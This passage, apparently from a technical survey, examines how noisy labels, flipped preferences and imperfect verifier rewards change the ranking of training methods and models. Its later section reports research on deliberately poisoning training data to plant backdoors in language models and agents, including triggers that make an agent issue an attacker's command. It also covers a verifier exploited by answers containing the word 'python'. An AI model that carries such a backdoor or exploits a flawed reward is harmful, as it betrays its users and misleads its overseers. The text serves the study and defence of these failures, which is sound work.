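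Model size does not explain the reversal, since the middle-sized model lost the most. The training methods also differed, as the researchers updated all of GPT-2's weights but trained only small added modules for the other two models. Chance variation also seems large. Llama-2 did better on sentiment with 30% of the labels reversed than with none, and its question-answering score fell from 85.7 to 52.2 at 30% noise, then rose to 73.9 at 40%. Qwen2's decline is steep and steady enough to make its fall below GPT-2 believable, but the crossing point of 20% is only approximate.

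Errors in the inputs did much less harm. With typing errors in 40% of the training reviews, Qwen2 still reached 94.2%.

### Reversed preferences

To collect preferences, developers show annotators two answers to the same question and ask which is better. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each answer a score r and assumes that an annotator prefers answer a to answer b with probability

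P = σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%, so the model already allows for some disagreement. A flipped comparison is a further error, in which the record shows the opposite of the annotator's choice. If flips occur at random at rate ε, the recorded probability is

P̃ = ε + (1 − 2ε)P.

As with symmetric noise in two classes, flipping fewer than half of the verdicts leaves the more common verdict on each pair unchanged, but it can still change the order of answers that annotators compare only indirectly. Suppose answer A scores 4 above C, and annotators compare the two directly. Answer B scores 3.8 above C, but annotators compare B only with D, and D with C, where D's score is halfway between those of B and C. With a fifth of all comparisons flipped, the fitted lead over C is 1.32 for A and 1.91 for B. B overtakes A because flips shrink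 one large lead more than they shrink the sum of two smaller ones.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and co-authors introduced in 2023, trains the language model on comparisons without fitting separate scores first. An answer's score is β·ln(π/π_ref), where π is the probability the model now gives the answer, π_ref is the probability it gave before this stage, and β is a setting. If m is the score of the recorded winner minus that of the loser, the loss is −ln σ(m), and its slope has size 1 − σ(m). When the better answer scores 3 higher, the slope is about 0.05 for a correct comparison, which widens the gap, and about 0.95 for a flipped one, which narrows it, so one flipped comparison offsets about twenty correct ones.

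Two variants change the loss to allow for flips at an assumed rate ε. Eric Mitchell's conservative DPO (2023) adds the loss for the recorded comparison and the loss for its reverse, with weights 1 − ε and ε. Robust DPO, which Sayak Ray Chowdhury, Anush Kini and Nagarajan Natarajan proposed in 2024, subtracts the second loss instead:

[(1 − ε)·L(m) − ε·L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

If the assumed rate is right, the average of this loss over all possible flips equals the ordinary loss without flips.

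The effect on the ranking follows from the formulas. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer the first of two answers, and both variants assume a flip rate of 20%. With unlimited comparisons, minimizing each loss gives the following preference for the first answer.

| Loss | No flips | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 75% | 65% |
| Conservative DPO | 65% | 59% |
| Robust DPO | 92% | 75% |

Standard DPO is exactly right on clean data, and robust DPO with an assumed flip rate ε of 20% is exactly right when 20% of labels are flipped. Their errors are equal at a true flip rate of ε/(2(1 − ε)), which is 12.5% here, whatever share of annotators prefers the first answer. Standard DPO has the smaller error below that rate, so a developer who assumes 20% when the true rate is 5% would do better with the standard loss.

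All three losses agree in every column on which answer the model prefers. The reversal concerns how strongly the model prefers it, and so how far training moves the model from its starting point, which β also controls. Multiplying β by 0.56 would make standard DPO produce the same change in the model on the flipped data as on clean data, at least for this pair of answers. An experiment that tuned β only for the robust variant would therefore exaggerate its advantage. Robust DPO's correction also increases chance variation. In this example, its estimate of the preference has 1.67 times the standard error of standard DPO's.

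These calculations assume that flips are random, and their advantage may disappear when flips follow a pattern. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of reinforcement learning from preferences in which the flips depended on features of the options. In some settings, this noise badly hurt a leading noise-robust method, and a method with no explicit correction often did better. An attacker who picks which comparisons to flip poses a different problem.

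### Why a verifier's errors may only slow learning

In reinforcement learning with a verifier, the model generates a group of answers to each question, often 8 or 16, and the verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

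Let TPR be the true positive rate, the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and FPR the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If a share p of the model's answers to a question are wrong, the average reward is (1 − p)·TPR + p·FPR. Subtracting it from the average reward for each kind of answer, and dividing by the standard deviation s, gives these average advantages:

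- for a right answer, p·J/s
- for a wrong answer, −(1 − p)·J/s

where J = TPR − FPR. A perfect verifier has J = 1. One that rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones has J = 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

When J is positive, right answers have the higher advantage on average and become more common. When J is zero, the rewards favour neither kind, and when J is negative, training makes wrong answers more common. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into an equation for the share of wrong answers over time,

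dp/dt = −η·(J/s)·p²(1 − p)²,

where η sets the size of the updates. J is the only factor that can be negative, so its sign decides the direction and its size affects only the speed. If half of the answers are wrong and the verifier errs equally often in both directions, halving J halves the speed.

If noise only slows learning, training on noisy targets with a fixed budget is like training on clean targets with a smaller one. This could reverse a ranking when one algorithm learns quickly but levels off early and another learns slowly but ends higher, because training would end before the slower one caught up.

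The argument depends on two conditions. First, nothing else in training may limit how far the model moves from its starting point. Many developers add a penalty for such movement, and training then settles where the penalty balances the rewards. Rad and colleagues show that this balance point depends on J, so noise lowers the final accuracy as well as slowing training.

Second, the verifier's errors must depend only on whether an answer is right. If the verifier always accepts some recognisable kind of wrong answer, the model can learn to produce it. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a verifier that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" brought a model's accuracy on arithmetic down to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When such answers are uncommon at first, the measured J starts close to 1 and falls as the model learns to produce them.

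### Testing the boundary

Rad's group tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 training problems and 594 validation problems, checked the programs with unit tests, and randomly flipped the verdicts at chosen rates. They trained the model five times in each condition, with two passes through the data and no penalty for diverging from the starting model. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

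| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Accuracy after training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The directions of learning match the theory, but the speeds do not. The equation predicts that learning at J = −0.1 should start at less than a tenth of the speed at J = 1, yet accuracy at J = −0.1 collapsed almost completely. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model wrote programs too long for the length limit. The verifier gave these programs no reward, which would have pushed J down further. The experiment tested only one negative value of J and none between 0 and 0.3, so it locates the boundary only roughly. It was also too short to show whether noisy training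 eventually catches up with clean training.

At J = 0.3, rejecting correct programs did less harm than accepting wrong ones. Rad's group link this to their formulas for late training, but those formulas imply the opposite, since under them errors disappear faster when the verifier never rejects a correct answer. The equation explains the result for early training. At 12.8% accuracy, a verifier whose only errors are rejecting correct answers gives few rewards, so s is small and each reward counts for more. Learning should then start about 2.3 times as fast as with a verifier whose only errors are accepting wrong answers. The two speeds are equal at 50% accuracy, and above that the order reverses. Which of two verifiers with the same J is better can therefore depend on the model's current accuracy.

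### Large gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported gains that the J criterion cannot explain. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with each of five kinds of reward. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Rewards for correct answers added 29.1 percentage points. Rewards for matching the model's own most common answer added 27.1, and rewards for matching answers labelled as wrong added 24.1. Rewards given by coin toss added 21.4, and rewards just for putting the answer in a box added 13.8.

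Rad and colleagues also used a coin-toss reward, which has J = 0, to train a different Qwen model on a different task, and the model gained only 0.6 points. Shao's group trained eight other models as well. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, improved with most of the rewards, but the Llama and OLMo models gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse.

The group traced much of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before training, the model did this in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training. The same sentence cut the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct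 from 36.8% to 15.2%, because Llama lacked the skill of reasoning in code.

Random rewards can strengthen a habit because of clipping, a safety limit in GRPO. Within one round of updates, the algorithm stops raising a word's probability once it has risen by a set proportion, such as 20%. A word with a probability of 0.9 can rise by at most 11%, so it never reaches the limit, while a word with a probability of 0.1 reaches it at 0.12. Random rewards push every word up and down equally often, but the limit blocks more of the upward pushes on unlikely words. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the consistent gain disappeared, and separate runs improved or worsened by chance.

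Other researchers dispute this account. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. According to Gupta and Joshi, the paper also calculated that the clipping bias is too small to provide a learning signal and found gains in models outside the Qwen family.

A third explanation is that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the comparison of rewards and again found that random and wrong rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. They hardly helped the version of the Qwen model already trained to follow instructions, and on a new benchmark that no model could have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao's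 own results fit this explanation. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held after the models' training data ended, the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

The starting model matters even within one family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compared two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one trained on 5 billion more tokens from a different mix of data. Both versions learned from the same stored answers with the same random rewards, but the outcomes differed. The difference can't be due to the random rewards happening to favor right answers, because both versions received the same rewards.

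### Were the wrong labels really wrong?

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the answers that Shao's group had labelled as wrong. In a sample of 20, eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the answer key listed only one, and sometimes the checking program failed to recognise a right answer written in a different form. Zhu and Kang used language models and manual checks to remove the right answers, which made up 16.4% of the data, and kept 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

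They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B again. With every label wrong, it scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct labels, whereas Shao and colleagues had found a gap of 5.0 points. The result was no better than rewarding boxed answers alone. Averaged over the benchmarks, the loss grew steadily from 1.5 points at 10% wrong labels to 9.8 at 100%. When the model had several attempts at each problem, the loss was larger, and the model solved fewer problems than before training.

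The correction answers only part of *Spurious Rewards*. The coin-toss rewards used no labels, so mislabelled answers cannot explain the 21.4 points they added. Zhu and Kang tested random labels, whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, and accuracy fell below that of the untrained model. But a random label is very different from a random reward, because it almost never matches an answer, and when it does, the answer it rewards is usually wrong.

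*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes inactive wrong labels, which the model never produces, from active ones, which it sometimes produces. When a label is inactive, every answer to its question gets zero reward, so the model learns nothing from that question. When a label is active, training reinforces it. The labels in the dispute were active, since they came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own mistakes. During training on them, the model earned 149% more reward than on correct labels.

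### An imperfect verifier at moderate noise

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP collection and tested it on 90 others, scoring each program by the share of its three unit tests it passed. In the main experiment, they inverted every test result in a randomly chosen share of the groups. They drew new groups each time a problem came up in training, so no problem's results were permanently wrong.

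With up to 20% of the groups inverted, the average score late in training stayed within 1 point of the clean score of 89.0%. At 30%, it dropped by about 2 points. These drops are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20%, the data are consistent with anything from a drop of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Inverting whole groups is an unusually mild kind of noise. It exactly reverses the advantages in a group, so the reversed groups cancel some of the others, and the remaining groups still push training in the right direction. When Plesner and colleagues inverted individual programs' results at a rate of 10%, the loss was larger, although J is 0.8 in both cases. One likely reason is that inverting a whole group has no effect when all 16 answers are right, because the rewards stay equal. Inverting a single reward in such a group gives that right answer an advantage of −3.9 and the others a small positive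 one. Groups with only right answers become more common as the model improves.

The next table shows the change in score relative to training with correct rewards for each of the four studies. For Plesner's group, it uses the highest score during training.

| Study | Model and test | Wrong reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | Coin toss | −7.7 |
| Shao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | Labels meant to be wrong, all questions | −5.0 |
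| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | Checked wrong labels, all questions | −9.0 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, MBPP | 20% of groups inverted | −0.4 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, MBPP | 50% of groups inverted | −30.1 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, MBPP | 10% of programs inverted | −3.6 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, MBPP | Small language model as verifier | −19.6 |
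| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | 20% of wrong accepted, 10% of right rejected | −2.2 |

Most of the conflict between "destructive" and "good enough" comes from comparing different noise rates. At 10%, Zhu and Kang's loss of 1.5 points is between the losses Plesner's group found for inverted groups and inverted programs. Gupta and Joshi attribute the remaining disagreement to the kind of error, because random flips cancel out, unlike a model's own mistakes. That is true at moderate rates, but at 50% random flips do more harm. Inverting half the groups removes nearly all information from the rewards, and Plesner's model lost 30 points. When half the labels are wrong, the other half still give perfect rewards, and Zhu and Kang's losses were in single figures. An average J for the whole data set does not show this difference or the danger of a weak judge. The small language model that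 Plesner's group used as a judge accepted more than 90% of right answers but also too many wrong ones, and the rewards it gave kept rising while the true score fell.

The experiments differ too much to settle the remaining questions. One team trained its model on mathematics that the model may have already seen, while the others trained theirs on programming. Plesner's group also added no noise to its penalty for badly formatted programs, so some of its model's improvement may have come from learning the format.

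### Ranking algorithms on a single model family

In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 training studies used a Qwen model. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewards assigned by coin toss raised the MATH-500 score by more than 20 points, so a 20-point gain there does not show that a new algorithm has learned from a noisy reward. Shao and colleagues retested two published methods that need few or no labels. Both matched correct rewards on Qwen models but usually gave no improvement on others. Comparing such a method with one that does use the rewards can therefore produce a tie on Qwen but a clear winner on Llama or OLMo. In the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues recommend testing on several model families and including random rewards as a control.

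Noise tolerance also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, close to its 75.9% without noise, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. The J criterion predicts slower learning in both cases. In another study they review, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. In Plesner's smaller comparison, GLM4 9B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B kept their order when 10% of the groups were inverted, with best scores of 90.0%, 89.1% and 65.1%. The order of the first two means little, because they were only half a point apart to begin with.

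Zhu and Kang found larger differences with naturally occurring errors. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a data set for translating questions into database queries, and found mistakes in 62% of them. Training on the original examples instead of corrected ones lowered the scores of five large models, from the Qwen, DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Llama families, by 5.7 to 12.1 points. These drops differ by up to 6.4 points, so two models whose clean scores are closer than that could swap ranks.

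Algorithms designed to withstand noise have had mixed results. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five alternatives to GRPO on data with half of the labels wrong, and none beat GRPO by more than 2 points on all benchmarks. One of the five corrects the updates for known error rates, and it failed even with the true rates. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that the same correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the verifier wrongly rejected answers in certain formats, so the algorithm's rank depends on the kind of error. Zhu and Kang compared all five algorithms with GRPO trained on clean data, not with the same five trained on clean data, so their experiment cannot show whether noise changed the algorithms' order.

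Yang and colleagues come closest to a full comparison. Their method replaces a label with the model's most common answer if that answer has become steadily more frequent. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems with inactive wrong labels and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Wrong labels | GRPO | GRPO with label replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% |
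| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% |

At 10% noise the two are nearly tied, with plain GRPO ahead on three of the six benchmarks, but at 50% plain GRPO trails on all six. The method relies on the model's most common answer being right, which is often true of models that learned strong mathematical habits in pretraining. If a model's most common answers are mostly wrong, the method would replace correct labels with wrong ones.

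## Training data poisoned on purpose

Random errors in labels, preferences or rewards partly cancel out because they are scattered across the data. A poisoning attacker can instead study the data and the learner, then corrupt only the examples that matter most. Results about average noise, such as the guarantee that symmetric errors leave the best guess unchanged, therefore no longer apply.

### What the attacker gains by choosing

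In the blood-pressure example, the band learner, which predicts the majority label in each band, withstood twelve scattered errors but not six in each of two bands. No other placement of twelve errors does it more harm, because it takes six to change a band's majority. The ranking also depends on which bands the attacker chooses. Errors in the top two bands put the cut-off learner ahead, but an attacker who wants to harm the cut-off learner would choose bands 6 and 7, and the band learner would keep its lead.

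The order therefore depends on which learner the attacker has in mind, and a fair comparison lets the attacker adapt to each one separately. If D is the clean training set, the worst-case error of learner A is

W_A(ε) = max R_A(D′),

where D′ ranges over every training set that differs from D in at most a share ε of its targets. In the example, W is 20% for the band learner and at least 30% for the cut-off learner. The breakdown point in robust statistics also allows for an adversary of this kind. For a large network, nobody can search all the possible training sets, so any attack that researchers try gives only a lower bound on W. A learner that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one.

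Training methods that show a network some examples more often than others can make an attacker's work easier. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (Horváth, Sintorn and Singh, 2026) examines such methods. A standard one shows examples with large gradients more often, which makes training steps less erratic when the labels are correct. But mislabelled examples also tend to have large gradients. If a share ε of the examples is mislabelled, and their average gradient is x times the average for the whole data set, the method uses a share εx of its steps on them. When the researchers mislabelled the quarter of the training images with the largest gradients, the method used 83% of its steps on those images, so x was about 3.3, and the trained network did no better than guessing.

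Their own method favours examples that are hard for some briefly trained networks and easy for others, since a mislabelled example is usually hard for all of them. Compared with ordinary training, it was 1.2 points less accurate with clean labels but 2.6 to 9.6 points more accurate with noisy labels, whether the errors were random or aimed at large gradients.

### Damage that a benchmark shows, and damage that it misses

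Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text of which a share ε was corrupted. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts fresh, clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly

Δ = C·ε^a.

In a smooth problem, the exponent a would be 2. A small share ε of poisoned data moves the model's parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and because the loss is flat near its minimum, it rises with the square of that movement. But the fitted exponents were not whole numbers, and both C and a grew with model size.

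A larger model can have larger values of C and a and still lose less than a small model at low poison rates. Suppose a small model has C = 1 and a = 0.8, and a large one has C = 2 and a = 1. Their curves cross at about 3% poison, and the large model loses less below that rate. Both parameters also drifted during training, so the crossing point would depend on when training stops. Δ compares each model with its own clean version, so a model can lose more than another and still predict better.

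General damage of this kind lowers scores on ordinary tests. A backdoor is different, because it is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If a share q of the test inputs contains the trigger, then

measured error = (1 − q)·(error without the trigger) + q·(error with the trigger).

On an ordinary benchmark, q is zero or close to it. Even if one test input in 10,000 contained the trigger and the model failed on every such input, the measured error would rise by at most 0.01 percentage points. A larger benchmark of the same kind would not help, since the share of triggered inputs would still be almost zero.

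Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor in models that they then trained as agents, which carry out tasks by issuing commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command of the attacker's choosing when a trigger was present. After pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned one. Once trained as agents, the poisoned models issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger, and unpoisoned agents never issued it.

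Choosing between models that may have learned from poisoned data requires a second ranking, by attack success, which measures how strongly the trigger produces the behaviour the attacker wanted. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) measured this for 22 language models in *POISONBENCH*. In one test, they poisoned 3% of the preference data so that a model would mention a chosen brand or political topic when it saw the trigger. Without the trigger, the mention rates of poisoned and clean copies differed by only 0.6 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B and 0.7 points for Qwen-1.5-14B. With the trigger, mentions rose by 0.7 points in Yi and by 81.9 points in Qwen.

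### Early findings on model size

The first experiments on whether larger language models are easier to poison had mixed results. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters on many tasks at once. In one attack, 100 poisoned examples taught a model to judge any text containing a certain phrase as positive. The 3-billion-parameter model misjudged negative texts with that phrase more than twice as often as the smallest model. Its error rate was already near 100%, so the largest model's could hardly be higher.

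A second attack was meant to make the models fail at any task when the phrase appeared. This time the smallest model lost 36.9 points and the largest lost 25.0. On inputs without the phrase, a poisoned model scored 47.4 and an unpoisoned one 46.2. The results of some versions of this attack depended heavily on chance. When Wan and colleagues poisoned 18 of the training tasks, the average loss ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points across training runs.

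In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples of which up to 2% were poisoned. Larger models more readily learned to comply with harmful requests (p = 0.001 after five passes through the data) and picked up a political bias (p = 0.022). They also tended to be quicker to learn a backdoor that made them write insecure code in a certain year, but that trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.129).

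Gemma-2 was the exception, since its larger versions learned the first two behaviours less readily than its smallest. Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs, might explain this, or that the 2-billion-parameter version might be unusually vulnerable. Without Gemma-2, the trend was significant for all three behaviours after the first pass. But excluding a family because its results differ makes the remaining evidence look stronger than it is. The scores for harmful answers also rewarded specific and convincing responses, so a larger model could score higher partly because it writes better answers.

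PoisonBench shows that the trend with model size can depend on the attack, even within one model family. Besides inserting names, Fu and colleagues poisoned 5% of another preference data set to make a model's answers worse when the trigger appeared. The table gives average attack success for a smaller and a larger model in each of six families.

| Family | Sizes compared | Names inserted, smaller → larger | Quality lowered, smaller → larger |
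|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5B, 32B | 8.0 → 54.0 | 16.3 → 33.5 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 4B, 14B | 36.8 → 81.9 | 24.5 → 28.7 |
| OLMo | 1B, 7B | 9.7 → 15.0 | 13.1 → 17.3 |
| Gemma-2 | 2B, 9B | 10.6 → 8.9 | 20.1 → 24.9 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6B, 9B | 2.3 → 0.7 | 24.1 → 26.9 |
| Llama-2 | 7B, 13B | 66.9 → 12.0 | 20.2 → 24.0 |

When the attack inserted names, the larger model was more susceptible in three families and less susceptible in the other three. When the attack lowered answer quality, the larger model was more susceptible in all six. This may be partly because the second attack is measured by the drop from a clean copy's quality score, and a model that normally writes better answers can lose more points. Kendall's tau between the two attacks is only 0.15 across these twelve models, so a ranking by the success of one attack is a poor guide to the ranking for another.

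General ability doesn't predict attack success any better than size does. Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are similar in size, and each generation is stronger than the last. Attack success for inserted names fell from 66.9 to 42.5 to 18.4, but for lowered quality it rose from 20.2 to 29.1 and then stayed almost level at 28.7.

### Shares and numbers of poisoned documents

All these experiments poisoned fine-tuning data. In pretraining, a larger model usually also gets more text, so a fixed share of poison means more poisoned documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, kept the number of poisoned documents constant instead. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and planted a backdoor that made a model write gibberish after a trigger. The attack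 worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100.

Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. They worked about equally well on every model size, even though these shares differ by a factor of about 22. Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

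The band learner suggests why the share of poisoned documents matters so little. Six wrong labels in a band of ten patients determine the learner's prediction for that band, no matter how many patients are in other bands. A rare trigger works like a band with no correct examples, so the poisoned documents are the model's only evidence about what follows the trigger. Adding clean text without the trigger doesn't contradict that evidence, but it can still reduce the effect of the poisoned documents. In a related experiment, Souly and colleagues found that long training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

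Hu and colleagues varied only the size of the model. They pretrained three sizes on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then gave each model a full course of further training on clean data. The table shows how often the agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts, using the stronger of two poisoning methods.

| Parameters | Trigger that occurs in ordinary use | Rare trigger |
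|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Attack success rose with model size for both triggers, and the clean training afterwards did not remove the backdoor. But the percentages depend on the number of attempts. If all prompts were equally susceptible, the first column would correspond to single-attempt success rates of 0.4%, 2.3% and 7.9%. The largest model is the most susceptible by either measure, but its 92.7% doesn't mean that the agent nearly always obeys the trigger.

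### Why the findings differ

Souly's and Hu's results conflict partly because the two groups held different things constant. In Souly's main comparison, larger models were trained on the same number of poisoned documents as smaller ones but on much more clean text, and the attack worked about equally well. If the extra clean text weakens the attack even slightly, larger models must have learned more from each poisoned document, which agrees with Hu's finding. If it has no effect on the attack, Souly's result suggests that model size made no difference.

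The gibberish attack also worked too well to show much about the effect of model size. It raised perplexity by more than 200 in every model, and a rise of 50 is already enough to make text visibly broken. Wan's first attack had the same problem in models above 3 billion parameters. Differences between models are easiest to see when an attack works only some of the time, as in Hu's experiment.

The planted behaviours also differed in difficulty. Souly's models only had to write gibberish, whereas Hu's agent had to issue a particular working command in the middle of a task. When Hu's group cut the poison to 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly's models needed, the 4-billion-parameter agent responded to the rare trigger on only 1.4% of prompts. That result comes from a single run, and a run with twenty times as much poison gave only 0.8%. The number of poisoned documents needed may therefore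 be nearly constant for a given behaviour, but 250 are not enough for every behaviour.

Souly and colleagues measured their pretraining backdoors before any further training, while Hu and colleagues measured theirs afterward. Hu's group suggest that larger models are better at retaining rare associations. If so, model size would matter more after further training. Souly's group cite a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and co-authors in which backdoors were more likely to survive safety training in larger models, although Hubinger's group did not plant them during pretraining.

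The recent evidence suggests that a larger model is usually at least as easy to poison as a smaller one from the same family, given the same number of poisoned examples. The exceptions, Gemma-2 and some of the inserted-name results, come from fine-tuning. Hu's models had at most 4 billion parameters and Souly's at most 13 billion, so it is unclear whether either trend holds for the largest current models.

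### Defences designed for accidents

A method that tolerates random errors may do little against a backdoor. Fu and colleagues tried robust DPO, the version of direct preference optimisation that corrects for random flips, on Llama-2-7B. Average attack success was 28.6, compared with 30.0 for standard DPO. The correction strengthens whatever preference is in the data, whether genuine or planted. In a backdoor attack, the reversed comparisons all contain the trigger, so for triggered inputs the correction strengthens the attacker's preference.

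Another variant, IPO, had a lower attack success than standard DPO, at 22.7, but it also scored lower for behaving normally without the trigger, at 88.4 compared with DPO's 93.5.

Filtering out suspicious examples involves a similar trade-off. Wan and colleagues removed the 6.3% of training examples with the highest loss, which included half of the poisoned ones, and retrained their 3-billion-parameter model. The attack's success fell from 92.8% to 35.2%, and accuracy on ordinary validation data fell by 3.0%. Stopping training after two passes through the data instead of ten lowered the attack's success to 21.4% and reduced accuracy by 4.5%. The undefended model therefore ranks first on ordinary accuracy but last on resistance to the attack.

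The filter's performance also depended on when the losses were measured. Wan's group had measured them after two passes through the training data. After six, the model had fitted the poisoned examples so well that catching half of them would have meant discarding 53.2% of the training set. The attack was not designed to evade the filter, so these figures may overstate the protection against an attacker who expects one.

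### An order that holds

Poisoning does not always change a ranking. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* compared TabPFN, a transformer that predicts from a whole table at once, with XGBoost on 49 data sets. TabPFN's average accuracy was higher than XGBoost's by 0.026 on clean data and by 0.014 to 0.046 under eight attacks. The table shows the results for the only three attacks that involved wrong labels. The leads were calculated from unrounded figures.

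| Training data | TabPFN | XGBoost | TabPFN's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.854 | 0.828 | 0.026 | 0.010 to 0.047 |
| Wrong labels in dense regions | 0.828 | 0.782 | 0.046 | 0.030 to 0.066 |
| Wrong labels at class centres | 0.855 | 0.827 | 0.029 | 0.015 to 0.048 |
| Wrong labels near the boundary | 0.843 | 0.819 | 0.024 | 0.009 to 0.044 |

XGBoost would have overtaken TabPFN only if an attack had lowered TabPFN's score by 0.026 more than XGBoost's. The attack near the boundary came closest to reversing the ranking, but it narrowed the gap by only 0.002. The attack in dense regions hurt XGBoost more than TabPFN, even though it was designed to exploit how TabPFN and similar models make predictions.

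TabPFN's lead is less certain under one of the other attacks, which replaced feature values with their ranks. Its lead there was 0.020, with an interval that includes zero (−0.014 to 0.051). The researchers fixed the strength of each attack in advance and did not search for the worst possible errors for either model, so a stronger attack might reverse the order.

Models with similar clean accuracies can change places more easily. On 24 of the data sets, TabPFN and two similar transformers, TabICL and Mitra, had clean accuracies of 88.2%, 88.8% and 88.1%. Wrong labels in dense regions lowered these by 3.7, 3.3 and 2.8 points. TabICL stayed first and Mitra moved just ahead of TabPFN, with all three within about a point of each other. Replacing the feature values with ranks, which corrupts the inputs but leaves the labels correct, lowered the clean accuracies by 8.0, 10.1 and 0.4 points and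 moved Mitra from last place to first.

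## How to test whether a ranking survives corruption

Mitra overtook TabPFN when labels in dense regions were wrong, but the two models finished within a point of each other, so either the wrong labels or chance may have caused the swap. An experiment can distinguish these explanations only if it is designed from the start to account for chance.

### The procedure

1. Fix the learners. Before training starts, write down each one's model type, loss, stopping rule and settings, or the procedure and number of trials for tuning them.
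2. Choose the kinds of noise and the rates. Use at least one random and one patterned kind, and place several rates close together where the curves may cross. After corrupting the labels, count how many are actually wrong.
3. Give every learner the same wrong labels on the same examples. When raising the rate from 10% to 20%, keep the existing errors and add new ones, so that the curve doesn't jump because a different set of examples is wrong.
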